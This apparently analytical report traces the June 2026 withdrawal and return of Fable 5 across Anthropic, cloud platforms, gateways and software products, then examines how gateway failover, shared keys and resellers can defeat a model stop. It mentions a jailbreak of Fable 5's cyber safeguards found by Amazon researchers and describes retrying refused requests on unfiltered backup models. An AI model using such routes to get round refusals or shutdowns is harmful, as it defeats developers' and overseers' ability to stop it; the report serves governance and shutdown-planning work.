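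AWS posted its notice at 9:26 pm. The copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) says that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions, and that other models are not affected. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) gives the same time. Both services copied AWS's notice, so they show when AWS posted it but not when Bedrock stopped serving Fable 5. If AWS revoked access before posting, Bedrock customers lost Fable 5 at least half an hour before Willison did. If AWS posted the notice before revoking access, as Anthropic had, customers may have kept the model longer.

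The wording of AWS's notice is consistent with both companies' documents on Bedrock. Anthropic couldn't reach the servers, so it asked AWS to revoke access, and AWS did.

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with Anthropic who said the company had been given 90 minutes to pull the model. If the 90 minutes began when the letter arrived, they ended at 6:51 pm, about three hours before Willison lost access. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), published at 12:25 am, dates the shutdown to "late on Friday", which is consistent with Willison's log. The 90 minutes may have started later, or the deadline may have been less strict than it sounded. There are no reports that the government penalised Anthropic for the delay.

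### Google Cloud, Microsoft and OpenRouter

GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot on 12 June, but nobody seems to have measured when requests there began to fail.

Google left even less of a record. Google Cloud's release notes, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026), record the arrival of Fable 5 on 9 June. The next entry, on 15 June, is about training a Gemini model. The notes don't mention Fable 5's withdrawal or return, although they do record when Google retired several preview versions of Gemini. An engineer who relied on them would have concluded that Fable 5 had been available all summer.

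The evidence that Fable 5 was withdrawn from Google Cloud and Foundry comes mainly from Anthropic. On 12 June Anthropic said it was disabling the model for all its customers, and on 30 June it said it would re-enable access on both platforms. That is good enough for most purposes, since the model was so widely discussed that a Google customer who still had access would probably have said so. Anthropic could have turned the model off itself in Foundry, but on Google Cloud it presumably had to ask Google, as it asked AWS.

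The best evidence for OpenRouter, the gateway described earlier, comes from an outside monitor. AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* reports the results of tests run every five minutes on the Anthropic API and OpenRouter, and it still listed Fable 5 as offline on 20 June. It doesn't show when OpenRouter's requests first failed.

### Gateways and products that used Fable 5

Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products reacted at different speeds. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, was among the fastest. Pingoru's *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026) lists Notion's notice at 11:04 pm on Friday. Notion removed the model from its personal assistant and moved customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8.

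Netlify, a web-hosting company that also runs a gateway, posted a notice at 4:25 am on Saturday. By then requests to Fable 5 were already failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). The stop reached Netlify's customers without any action by Netlify, because the model behind its gateway was no longer available.

On Saturday, users of GitLab, a platform for software developers, could still choose Fable 5 from a menu, but they got an error when they did. According to GitLab's *2026-06-13* (2026), the failures set off alerts in GitLab's systems until its engineers released a fix that removed the model from the menu.

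Vercel, another hosting company with a gateway, suspended Fable 5 for all users. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, the company cites the government's directive and says it doesn't know if or when the model will return.

LLM Gateway, a smaller gateway, gave a different reason. *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, its notice, attributes the suspension to a "usage-policy matter" with Anthropic and doesn't mention the government. The phrase either loosely describes the government's order or refers to a separate dispute, and the notice is undated, which makes it harder to tell which. LLM Gateway removed the model from both its routes, through Anthropic and through Bedrock, and set its software to stop choosing Fable 5 as a fallback.

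### Sessions in progress

9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* quotes Anthropic's announcement that existing Fable 5 sessions would "end with an error". New sessions in Anthropic's own products would start with the user's default model or Opus 4.8. Developers who used the API got no substitute model, so their requests failed until they changed the model's name in their software.

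An agent in the middle of a job would have stopped at its next step, because each step is a new request. The steps it had already completed would not have been undone. If the airline's agent had cancelled a traveller's old flight but not yet booked the new one, the cancellation would have stood, and somebody at the airline would have had to notice the missing booking. Notion avoided that problem for its custom agents by switching them to Opus 4.8, but this meant a different model was doing the work.

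It isn't known whether Anthropic let answers already in progress at 9:59 pm finish. Willison's script couldn't show this because its prompts took only a few seconds to answer.

### Amazon's part

Amazon influenced the withdrawal before anyone asked AWS to revoke access. Its researchers had used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to reveal information about cyberattacks, which it was supposed to withhold. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to press reports that Nolan collects. Anthropic later confirmed that the directive came after the government learned of the Amazon researchers' report.

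It's unclear whether Amazon volunteered the information. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon said that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it doesn't share the details, which suggests the government asked but doesn't confirm it.

AWS could have removed Fable 5 from Bedrock on its own, but this would have done little to reduce the risk, because an attacker could have opened an account with Anthropic or Google instead. A warning to the government could lead to the model's withdrawal from every platform, as Amazon's did. However, there is no evidence that Amazon asked for a withdrawal, and it may have expected the government to demand a fix.

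Amazon's position was still awkward. Critics could point to its competing models, and defenders to its stake in Anthropic and the fees it would lose, but neither is strong evidence of a motive. Anthropic, which had the most reason to complain, later reviewed the evidence with Amazon and worked with it on a common way of rating such findings.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have known at first exactly what it was accused of. In its statement on Friday, it said it had reviewed a report that it "believe[d]" was the basis of the directive, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. A host that finds a fault in a model might be expected to send the developer a full report first, but it is not public whether Amazon had done so by Friday.

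### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government, Amazon and Anthropic have described the danger in very different amounts of detail. Amazon has said almost nothing publicly about what its researchers found, so outsiders know about the report only from Anthropic and unnamed officials.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak in the model's safeguards, that the administration then asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. Another official told Axios that competing models didn't pose the same risk because none was more capable than Mythos.

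Semafor reported a further suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but couldn't establish the basis for it. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

In its first account, on the Friday, Anthropic made the bypass sound trivial. It said the user had asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June it added a slightly more serious detail, that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. But Anthropic had by then given the same tasks to other models, and it reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

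These tests are good evidence against the claim that the prompts had released some special power of Fable 5, but they do less to rule out that a slightly different prompt might. The underlying model is much better at hacking than Haiku, and officials had no way of knowing in three days how far the bypass could be extended. Anthropic replies that it had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so a small bypass would reach only the harmless tasks at the edge of what they blocked. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities, although Anthropic expects someone eventually will.

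Anthropic has the stronger case on the public evidence. It named the models it tested and described the results, while the government never published its evidence. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, also agreed that the safeguards were very strong, both before and after the repair. But Anthropic is the one that made their judgement public, and outsiders can't check that it repeated the right experiment as long as the Amazon report stays private.

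The two sides also disagree about what warning Anthropic got. Nolan's source said that nobody had told the company of a national security threat before the 90-minute demand. Politico described several earlier calls in which Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, and on one of them Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him that this was a bad decision. Both accounts could be partly true if the officials discussed the bypass without calling it a national security threat, though Anthropic at least knew that the government was unhappy.

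The decision seems to have involved few government agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). A review might have brought in officials able to run Anthropic's comparison with weaker models before the order rather than after it. It would also have taken time, and the delay could have been harmful if the danger was real.

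### The return

Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, came back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use it again. The department's letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

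This order makes sense if the problem was knowing who the users were. Anthropic could name every organisation that had Mythos 5, and the government could approve them one at a time. Fable 5 was open to the public, so the government instead had to be convinced that the model's safeguards were adequate.

Anthropic spent the time training a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before, mostly in routine coding and debugging, so the restored model was somewhat less useful for the work many customers had bought it to do. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models likely to matter for national security.

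Other Claude models kept running throughout. On 29 June, Microsoft announced the general availability of Claude in Foundry while the two newest Claude models were still off, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026).

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic announced this in a post, which Willison preserves, and promised to start restoring access the next day. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own API and products on 1 July. Anthropic promised only that it would restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry "as quickly as possible".

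Bedrock was among the first platforms to restore Fable 5. Classmethod, a Japanese consultancy that resells Claude, got an answer from the model on Bedrock at 2:50 am on 1 July. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) shows that access was only partly restored. A request that AWS could send to any of three US regions worked. Requests through the worldwide route failed from both Virginia and Tokyo, although AWS's software listed the model as active in both places. The model was missing from Bedrock's newer endpoint, but Classmethod hadn't tested that endpoint before the withdrawal, so Fable 5 may never have been there.

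News that Fable 5 was back on Bedrock spread slowly. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own service returned on 1 July, but describes AWS as still working to get the model back. Amazon later announced in an undated post that Fable 5 was available again through both of its products.

GitHub's *@AnthropicAI's Claude Fable 5 is now re-enabled* (2026) announced the model's return to Copilot on 1 July. Vercel's gateway restored it the same day. In *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, Zheng (2026) advised customers to name backup models in case the stricter classifiers refused a request. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says only that access on Google Cloud and Foundry followed soon after 1 July.

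It's less clear how fully Mythos 5 returned. On 30 June, Anthropic said it was still working with the government on access for the rest of its Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad. On 1 July it reported that it had restored access to both models, but Info-Tech described Mythos 5 that week as limited to about 100 approved organisations.

Reports that Fable 5 returned on 18 June were wrong. AI Pulse's monitor still listed it as offline two days later, and The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) described both models as suspended on 23 June. Status pages are a poor guide to when a model returns. Netlify, for example, marked its incident "resolved" on 15 June, more than two weeks before the model was available again anywhere.

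| Service | First notice of the withdrawal | Evidence of when requests failed | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | 8:50 pm, 12 June | 9:59 pm, measured on one account | 1 July |
| Amazon Bedrock | 9:26 pm, 12 June | None | Working on one US route by 2:50 am, 1 July |
| Claude Platform on AWS | None separate from Anthropic's | None | Confirmed, but undated |
| Google Cloud | None in its release notes | None | Soon after 1 July |
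| Microsoft Foundry | None known | None | Soon after 1 July |
| GitHub Copilot | 12 June | None | 1 July |
| OpenRouter | None known | Offline in an outside test on 20 June | Unknown |
| Notion | 11:04 pm, 12 June | None | Incident closed at 6:08 pm, 1 July |
| Netlify's gateway | 4:25 am, 13 June | Already failing at 4:25 am | Unknown |
| GitLab | 13 June | Errors on 13 June | Unknown |
| Vercel's gateway | Undated | None | 1 July |
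| LLM Gateway | Undated | None | Unknown |

### A refused request and an obeyed order

By Sacks's account, the government first asked Anthropic to repair or withdraw Fable 5, and Anthropic kept selling it. AWS did too, although researchers at its parent company had found the bypass. The government's letter then changed Anthropic's legal position by making it subject to an order. The model was off within hours, even though Anthropic's opinion of the danger hadn't changed and it said publicly that it thought the order was mistaken.

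The June withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of how a platform would respond if only the developer wanted a model stopped. AWS had strong reasons to agree when Anthropic asked it to revoke access. A government order backed the request, Amazon's own chief executive had raised the alarm, and refusing might have exposed AWS to the same export laws. Without the order, AWS might have asked for evidence first or complied just as quickly, and the events of June don't help much in judging which is more likely.

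The case shows that Anthropic was able to reach someone at AWS on a Friday evening with the authority to revoke two models in every region. Larkfield did not manage this with Brannock in the earlier example. We can't tell how quickly AWS acted, because neither company has published the time of the request.

Fable 5 was also unusually easy to withdraw. Anthropic said it was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been available for only three days, and the model it replaced was still running. Few customers could have come to depend on it. A company would probably hesitate longer to withdraw a model that had been in use for a year, as O'Brien and colleagues feared.

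There is also no sign that anyone erased the weights. Bedrock was serving Fable 5 again within about a day of the government lifting the controls, so AWS either had kept the weights on its servers or could reload them quickly. A customer sees the same error message in both cases. Willison's log shows that one account lost Fable 5 at 9:59 pm, but nobody outside Anthropic and the cloud providers could have checked whether some other account still had it.

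## What happens to a stop when the model is reached through a reseller or gateway?

In June 2026 Anthropic, AWS and Google all stopped serving Fable 5, so gateways soon had nowhere to send requests for it. Most stops involve fewer providers. If AWS alone had withdrawn the model, a gateway could have sent the same requests to Anthropic or Google, and many of its customers wouldn't have noticed.

### How a gateway chooses an operator

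The airline's software sends the gateway the name of a model, and the gateway looks up which operators serve it. LLM Gateway, for example, lists three providers for Claude Fable 5 and sends each request to one that can handle the prompt's length.

Under its published routing rule, OpenRouter tries any provider that had a significant outage in the last 30 seconds after all the others. Among the others, it favours the cheapest, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. In OpenRouter's example, provider A charges $1 per million tokens, B charges $2 and C charges $3, and B has had recent outages. A is nine times as likely as C to get the request first, and OpenRouter tries B last.

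Cable (2026), in *Anthropic API vs Bedrock vs Claude Platform on AWS (2026)*, gives the same list prices for Claude on Anthropic's own API and on Bedrock, so if neither has had an outage, OpenRouter's rule should split requests between them about evenly. The airline's travellers could be split evenly between AWS's servers and Anthropic's without the airline having chosen that.

It's harder to tell what Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, does in its AI Gateway. Chen and Lu wrote in *Unifying Workers AI and AI Gateway into a single AI control plane* (August 2026) that customers still had to know which provider hosted a model, and that Cloudflare planned to let them name only the model. But Cloudflare had promised in an earlier post that if a provider went down, the gateway would automatically switch to another that offered the same model. Perhaps the switching covered only some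 models or ways of calling them.

A company can also run gateway software itself. LiteLLM's *Router* describes a program that spreads requests across Azure, Bedrock and other services, and tries a different region if a request fails. A developer trying to close every route to its model would then have no gateway company to contact, and might not know the program existed.

### How a withdrawal can turn into a detour

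Suppose AWS withdraws Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Bedrock at noon, while Anthropic and Google continue to serve it. A minute later, a traveller asks the airline's chatbot a question.

1. The airline's software sends the question to OpenRouter with the name of the model.
2. OpenRouter picks Bedrock and gets a server error.
3. OpenRouter sends the same question to Anthropic, which answers it.
4. For the next 30 seconds, OpenRouter tries Bedrock last. After that it may try Bedrock first again, get another error and move on in the same way, until somebody takes Bedrock off its list for that model.

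The traveller sees a normal answer, perhaps a second late. That is the desired result if the fault was in AWS's servers, but if it was in the model, the traveller is still using the faulty model on another company's servers.

Whether a gateway reroutes a request depends partly on which error the operator sends. OpenRouter doesn't reroute every failed request. If the request was badly formed, for example, it returns the error straight to the customer. Its guide to failover doesn't cover "not found" or "access denied", which seem the most likely errors for a deliberately withdrawn model, so some requests might fail instead of being rerouted. Gateways also change these rules. According to Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026), its gateway used to treat Google's rejection of a credential as a server fault and retry the request. Since October 2026 it has reported a credential error without retrying.

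An operator can't rely on its choice of error code, though, because another gateway may handle the code differently. A stop works only if every operator withdraws the model or the gateway disables the model's name. LLM Gateway disabled the name for Fable 5, and requests for it then returned error 410, the standard code for something that is gone. Disabling the name blocks every route through that gateway, but the airline can still get the model through another gateway or its own cloud account.

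A gateway can also cut off access by accident. In August 2025, a database failure took down OpenRouter's routing for about 50 minutes. Customers who depended on it lost access to every model, although the models themselves were presumably still working.

Cancelling an answer halfway through may not stop the model either. OpenRouter warns that Bedrock, Google and several other providers don't support cancellation, so the connection closes but the model finishes the answer and the customer pays for it. For a chatbot this wastes a little money and probably does no harm, since nobody receives the rest of the text.

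### Falling back to a different model

Besides falling back to the same model at another operator, OpenRouter can fall back to a different model, but only if the customer has listed one. OpenRouter's sample settings list Claude Sonnet 4.6 first and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini second. Vercel's *Model Fallbacks* (2026) describes a similar list, which the company's gateway tries in order. The gateway company ngrok lets a customer save such a list under a name the customer chooses, such as "chat-default", so the airline's software may not mention any real model.

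If a model is dangerous, switching to a different one is close to what a safety team would want, because the chatbot keeps working and no one gets answers from the faulty model. The airline may never have tested the backup with its own instructions, but it can at least find out which model answered, because OpenRouter includes the model's name in each response.

A switch helps much less if the problem is the customer. A fraudster who loses access to Claude could have GPT-5.4 mini writing the same emails a second later, and OpenAI might not know that Anthropic had just cut that customer off.

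Refusals of single requests can be bypassed in the same way, because OpenRouter also tries the backup models when a moderation filter refuses a request, and it suggests using an unfiltered model for this purpose. This only works when the refusal is returned as an error. If the model itself declines in its reply, OpenRouter treats the reply as a success and passes it on. OpenRouter lists this as a limitation, but it helps anyone who wants to prevent a refused request from being retried on another model.

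### Whose account the request uses

A gateway can send requests to an operator through its own account or the customer's. A customer that pays OpenRouter with prepaid credits uses OpenRouter's accounts. A customer that already has an account with AWS or Anthropic can instead have the gateway store its key, the password its software uses to access that account.

When many customers share a gateway's account, a restriction on that account can affect all of them. LiveKit, which makes software for voice and video agents, resells access to Google's Gemini models. On 11 June 2026, Google mistakenly put a usage cap on LiveKit's account, and some requests from LiveKit's customers began to fail. According to LiveKit's *Intermittent errors for Google Gemini models via Inference* (2026), automatic failover to another Gemini deployment reduced the disruption, but requests still failed whenever that deployment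 was full. Nearly six hours passed between LiveKit's first notice and its last. Deliberately suspending the account would presumably have affected the same customers, most of whom would have done nothing wrong.

Shared accounts also make it harder to find who is misusing a model, because the operator sees only the gateway's account. OpenRouter knows which customer sent a request, but doesn't store prompts for most purposes unless the customer opts in. The operator and OpenRouter would have to match their records to connect a harmful prompt with the person responsible. Cloudflare's gateway logs prompts and answers by default, which would make that matching easier.

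With the customer's own key, Anthropic can suspend the airline and leave everyone else alone. But the suspension may not hold. By default, according to OpenRouter's *BYOK* (the letters stand for "bring your own key"), if the customer's keys fail, OpenRouter sends the request through its own shared account. If the airline has keys for three operators, the order might be:

1. Bedrock, Google and Anthropic, on the airline's own accounts
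2. Bedrock, Google and Anthropic, on OpenRouter's accounts

Anthropic could therefore suspend the airline's account and, a moment later, answer the airline's requests sent under OpenRouter's name, probably without recognising them. The airline can turn off this fallback for each operator, but a customer suspended for misuse has no reason to. Ramp's *Bring your own key* describes the same default at another gateway.

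Cloudflare handles keys more strictly. Cloudflare's *Unified Billing* says the gateway first uses any key sent with the request, then any key the customer has stored, and otherwise Cloudflare's own account. The gateway checks whether a key exists, so a cancelled key should produce an error. If the airline then deleted the cancelled key, its requests would start using Cloudflare's account. Since 14 September 2026, customers have been able to prevent this with a setting that makes requests to outside providers fail if there is no key.

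If a provider rejects Cloudflare's own credentials, the customer now gets error 503, the general code for an unavailable service. The airline couldn't tell from that code whether Google had a brief fault or had cut off Cloudflare entirely.

The table shows what would probably happen to an airline that stores its own keys with OpenRouter and keeps the default settings, if OpenRouter treats each stop as a failure and reroutes.

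| The stop | What happens to the airline's requests |
|---|---|
| AWS withdraws the model from Bedrock | Google or Anthropic answers with the same model |
| Anthropic suspends the airline | The airline's other accounts answer, then OpenRouter's |
| Anthropic suspends OpenRouter | The airline's own keys still work; customers without keys move to Bedrock or Google |
| OpenRouter removes the model | A backup model answers, if the airline has listed one |
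| OpenRouter suspends the airline | They fail, but the airline can still call AWS, Google or Anthropic directly |
| Every operator withdraws the model | A backup model answers, if the airline has listed one |

### What gateways may do under their terms

The *Terms of Service* (2026) of OpenRouter, a gateway, allow it to add or remove models at any time and to close an account without notice, for any reason or none. OpenRouter normally refunds unused credits within 30 days, but not if the customer broke the rules. Its total liability to a customer is limited to the fees for the past 12 months or $100, whichever is greater. OpenRouter can therefore remove a model on suspicion alone with almost no legal risk.

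OpenRouter may also suspend a customer's access to a model at the request of the model's provider, and neither company has to show that the customer did anything wrong. This largely solves the problem of the shared account, since Anthropic could ask OpenRouter to remove one fraudster without cutting off everyone else. But Anthropic would first have to work out from OpenRouter's traffic that there was a fraudster. The terms only permit OpenRouter to comply, so any duty to do so would have to come from its private agreements with Anthropic and the cloud platforms.

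A suspended customer has to resolve the problem with the provider. That may be difficult for an airline that has dealt only with OpenRouter and has no account, contract or contact at Anthropic.

Large customers get somewhat better terms. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) normally gives a customer 30 days to fix a serious breach before OpenRouter can end the contract, but OpenRouter can end it immediately if the customer breaks its usage rules, which forbid acts such as illegal use and resale. Access to a particular model is no safer than under the ordinary terms, because either OpenRouter or the provider may cut it off without notice if the customer breaks the provider's rules.

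Cloudflare's *Service-Specific Terms* (2026) allow "immediate suspension of Cloudflare Services" if Cloudflare suspects that a customer has broken a model's terms. Many companies also use Cloudflare to protect and deliver their websites, so the terms, read literally, could let Cloudflare take down the airline's whole site over a suspected violation by the chatbot. Cloudflare seems unlikely to go that far except in an extreme case.

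Zenlayer's *Specific Product Terms* (2026), which cover another gateway, allow the company to remove models without notice and warn that export controls may affect which models are available. The terms date from 23 March 2026, nearly three months before export controls took Fable 5 offline. A gateway may struggle to apply such controls only to certain users. OpenRouter tries to tell providers which country a request came from, but admits that it can't always identify the country correctly. A provider ordered to stop serving one country could therefore still serve some users there, or block people elsewhere.

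### Software companies that build a model into their product

Many people use Claude inside another company's software and have no account with a developer, cloud or gateway. The software company chooses the model and the route to it, and can change either without telling its users. Programmers who use GitLab, for example, depend on GitLab to keep a model in its menu. When Fable 5 disappeared, GitLab didn't switch them to another model, so they had to choose one themselves.

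If the software company itself uses a gateway, responsibility passes down another step. OpenRouter holds its customers responsible for any breach of a model's terms by their own customers, so a coding tool with 100,000 users could in principle lose access to Claude because one of them broke the terms.

The best-documented case of a developer cutting off a software company is Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. In early June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would lose nearly all its direct capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI had recently been reported to be planning to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf* (2025) quotes Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder: "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of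 computing capacity.

Claude remained available in Windsurf. Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) explains that the company had some capacity from other providers, but not enough for all its users at such short notice. It ended direct access to Claude for free users and those on trials of its paid plan, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to draw people away from Claude. Free users could still use Claude in Windsurf by connecting their own key, so Anthropic might still serve the same person in the same program under a different account.

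Windsurf mainly lacked capacity, and with a month's notice it might have replaced most of what it lost. There is no sign that Anthropic asked the other providers to cut Windsurf off as well. It may not have wanted to, and its published terms for Bedrock don't list a customer's sale to a competitor as grounds for suspension. If Anthropic had been worried about safety, it would have had to persuade each of those providers to act.

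The cut didn't last long. On 16 July 2025 Windsurf announced that all its paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. By then the OpenAI deal had collapsed, and another AI company, Cognition, had agreed to buy Windsurf, which removed Anthropic's main objection.

### Resale without permission

OpenRouter bans its ordinary users from reselling access, and the Anthropic terms that AWS publishes include a similar ban, but some people resell access anyway. These unauthorized resellers have no agreement that lets the developer demand a suspension, and no reason to answer an urgent call outside working hours. The developer or platform can only look for the accounts they use and close them.

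In 2024 Microsoft found that a group was using stolen customer keys to reach OpenAI's models on Azure and selling the access to others. Microsoft revoked the access and sued, and a US court allowed it to seize a website that the group relied on. The court made the case public in January 2025. Although the models were OpenAI's, Microsoft was the company able to end the scheme because it issued the keys and controlled access to the service. Cancelling a stolen key also stops the rightful owner's software until the owner installs a new key, but that is a small problem compared with leaving the thief connected.

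Anthropic has faced the problem on a larger scale. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it reported that such companies got access through commercial services that resell it. One of these services ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

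Anthropic detected the activity itself and banned accounts, but the reseller has so many that losing one hardly matters. Anthropic also found that these services spread their traffic across cloud platforms as well as its own API. On Bedrock, Anthropic would have to ask AWS to close an account, and for most Claude models there, neither company keeps the prompts that might reveal the reseller.

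## What can the customer switch off, and how fast?

An airline that wants to stop its own chatbot already knows most of its accounts and doesn't need anyone's permission, whereas Anthropic has to find a reseller's accounts before it can close them. The airline can also act on weaker evidence, such as a few strange answers, because turning off the chatbot for an afternoon inconveniences only the airline and its travellers. Anthropic would hesitate to withdraw a model from thousands of companies on the same evidence.

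The simplest way to stop the chatbot is to shut down the program that sends the requests, which works no matter who runs the servers. This is a good method if one team runs one program. In a large company, dozens of teams may have built something on the same model without anyone keeping a full list, so it is safer to block the model in the company's cloud accounts. The company can do that in every account it owns, but not in another company's accounts.

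### Bedrock

AWS turns on every Bedrock model by default in its commercial regions, so to block a model, the customer has to write a rule that denies requests to it. AWS warns that deleting the agreement for a model doesn't block it, because the next request creates the agreement again. Forbidding staff to subscribe to the model doesn't block the first request either, because Bedrock starts the subscription in the background.

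A company with many AWS accounts can apply one rule across them through a service control policy. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, the policy restricts even an account's root user, its most powerful login. It doesn't restrict the management account, which the company uses to administer the others, so it wouldn't stop any agents running there.

The sample rule in AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock* blocks live requests and the creation of new batch jobs, in which a customer submits many prompts together for later processing. But the sample names only the permissions for Bedrock's older endpoint. The newer endpoint has its own permissions, so some of an airline's software could keep working after the airline copied the sample. The organisation-wide block tested in Classmethod's *Investigating the Cause of access_denied Errors with GPT-5.6 on Amazon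 Bedrock* denied both sets of permissions.

A Bedrock rule also doesn't cover copies of a model that the customer imported or runs on machines rented from AWS, according to AWS re:Post's *Implementing DeepSeek AI model restrictions across your AWS organization*. This matters for open-weight models like DeepSeek's, but not for Claude, because customers don't have its weights.

AWS's instructions for attaching a service control policy say that the change takes effect immediately. However, AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* warns that changes to permissions may not be visible everywhere at once, and doesn't say how long the delay can last. It is safer to assume there will be a delay, and a customer can check whether the change has taken effect by sending a test request from each account.

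AWS also strongly recommends trying a new policy on a few accounts before applying it to the whole organisation, because a mistake can lock people out of services they need. The airline should therefore write and test the rule before an emergency.

### Google Cloud and Foundry

Google Cloud customers can deny access to a model for a whole organisation, a folder of projects or a single project. Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models* states that a denial covers both live requests and batch predictions. A denial at a higher level normally overrides a permission at a lower one, but someone can exempt a project by setting it to override its parents. The denial also doesn't apply to models in the customer's own registry.

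A change to an organisation policy can take up to 15 minutes to apply fully, according to Google Cloud's *Create organization policies*. Removing one program's permission is usually faster, typically taking 2 minutes but possibly 7 or more, according to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*. Removing someone from a group can take hours and is generally slower than adding them. An airline that manages access to Claude through a group is therefore using the slowest of these three ways to remove access.

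In Foundry, the customer creates a named deployment of a model, and its software calls the model by that name. Deleting the deployment should make those calls fail. But Anthropic notes that customers can choose the names and create several deployments, so the airline might delete "claude-opus-5-5" and overlook "my-claude-deployment", which runs the same model. Anthropic's guide doesn't specify how quickly a deletion takes effect.

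A customer of Claude Platform on AWS could presumably stop every Claude model on that product at once by turning AWS's token service back off.

### Copilot, and a model that vanished on 3 March

GitHub left Fable 5 off by default for companies using Copilot and warned that nobody in an organisation could use the model while the setting stayed off. It did the same with Fable 5.1.

Most other models are now on by default. GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026) describes a default policy, introduced between 26 August and 1 September, that turns on any generally available model the administrator hasn't configured. Fable 5 is an exception because GitHub's data retention agreement doesn't cover it. Open-weight models are also exceptions.

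GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) says that when an administrator switches off the default policy, every model that follows it goes off immediately. But GitHub preserves any choice an administrator made for a particular model. Fable 5 can be on only if someone chose it, so switching off the default would leave it running, which an administrator in a hurry could easily miss.

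On 3 March 2026, some programmers reported a fault when Claude Opus 4.6 Fast disappeared from their Copilot menus. GitHub opened an incident for "degraded performance" at 20:31 UTC and closed it forty minutes later, after finding that administrators at the programmers' own organisations had removed the model. GitHub's *Claude Opus 4.6 Fast not appearing for some Copilot users* (2026) confirms that nobody outside those organisations lost access.

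The administrators had stopped the model for their staff without asking GitHub or Anthropic. They evidently hadn't told all their staff, and GitHub at first couldn't tell their decision from a breakdown. If they had removed the model because it was dangerous, other companies would still have been using it, and the incident report would have given them no reason to worry. GitHub doesn't give the administrators' reasons, which may have been ordinary ones such as price.

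The setting also applies only to the company's Copilot plan. A programmer with a personal plan could presumably keep using the model at home, or at work if the company's network allowed it.

### What a block can miss

The cloud companies' guides don't explain what happens to an answer already under way when a block takes effect. The platform probably checks permission only when a request arrives, in which case the answer would finish. A chatbot would produce a few more seconds of text, and an agent would complete its current step and fail at the next one.

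Batch jobs can run much longer. A Bedrock rule can block new ones, but the customer may have to stop those already running. AWS's *Stop a batch inference job* describes stopping them one at a time and doesn't mention whether a deny rule would end a running job. It's safest to block new jobs before stopping the old ones, because otherwise a program could start another while someone is still working through the list. It's also unclear whether Google's rule would end running jobs. Foundry doesn't offer batch processing for Claude, so it doesn't have this problem.

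When the airline's software signs in to a cloud, it gets an access token that works as a temporary pass. The token may keep working if the airline only disables the account that got it. If the airline blocks access to the model itself, the platform refuses the request even when the token is still valid.

Microsoft warns that after an administrator revokes a user's access, the user can't get new tokens but can keep using applications that rely on access tokens until the current token expires. Tokens from Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service, last 60 to 90 minutes by default. Some last 24 to 28 hours, but Microsoft can cancel those almost immediately when, for example, an administrator disables the account. Early cancellation requires support from both the customer's software and the service it is calling. Anthropic's Foundry guide says that tokens typically expire after an hour, which suggests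 that Claude customers usually get the shorter-lived kind.

On Google Cloud, a program often signs in through a service account, which is an identity for software rather than a person. Google Cloud can't revoke the account's tokens, which last up to an hour by default, or up to 12 hours if the customer has extended them. The customer can block the tokens immediately by disabling the account, but must then wait at least an hour before re-enabling it, or an old token could start working again.

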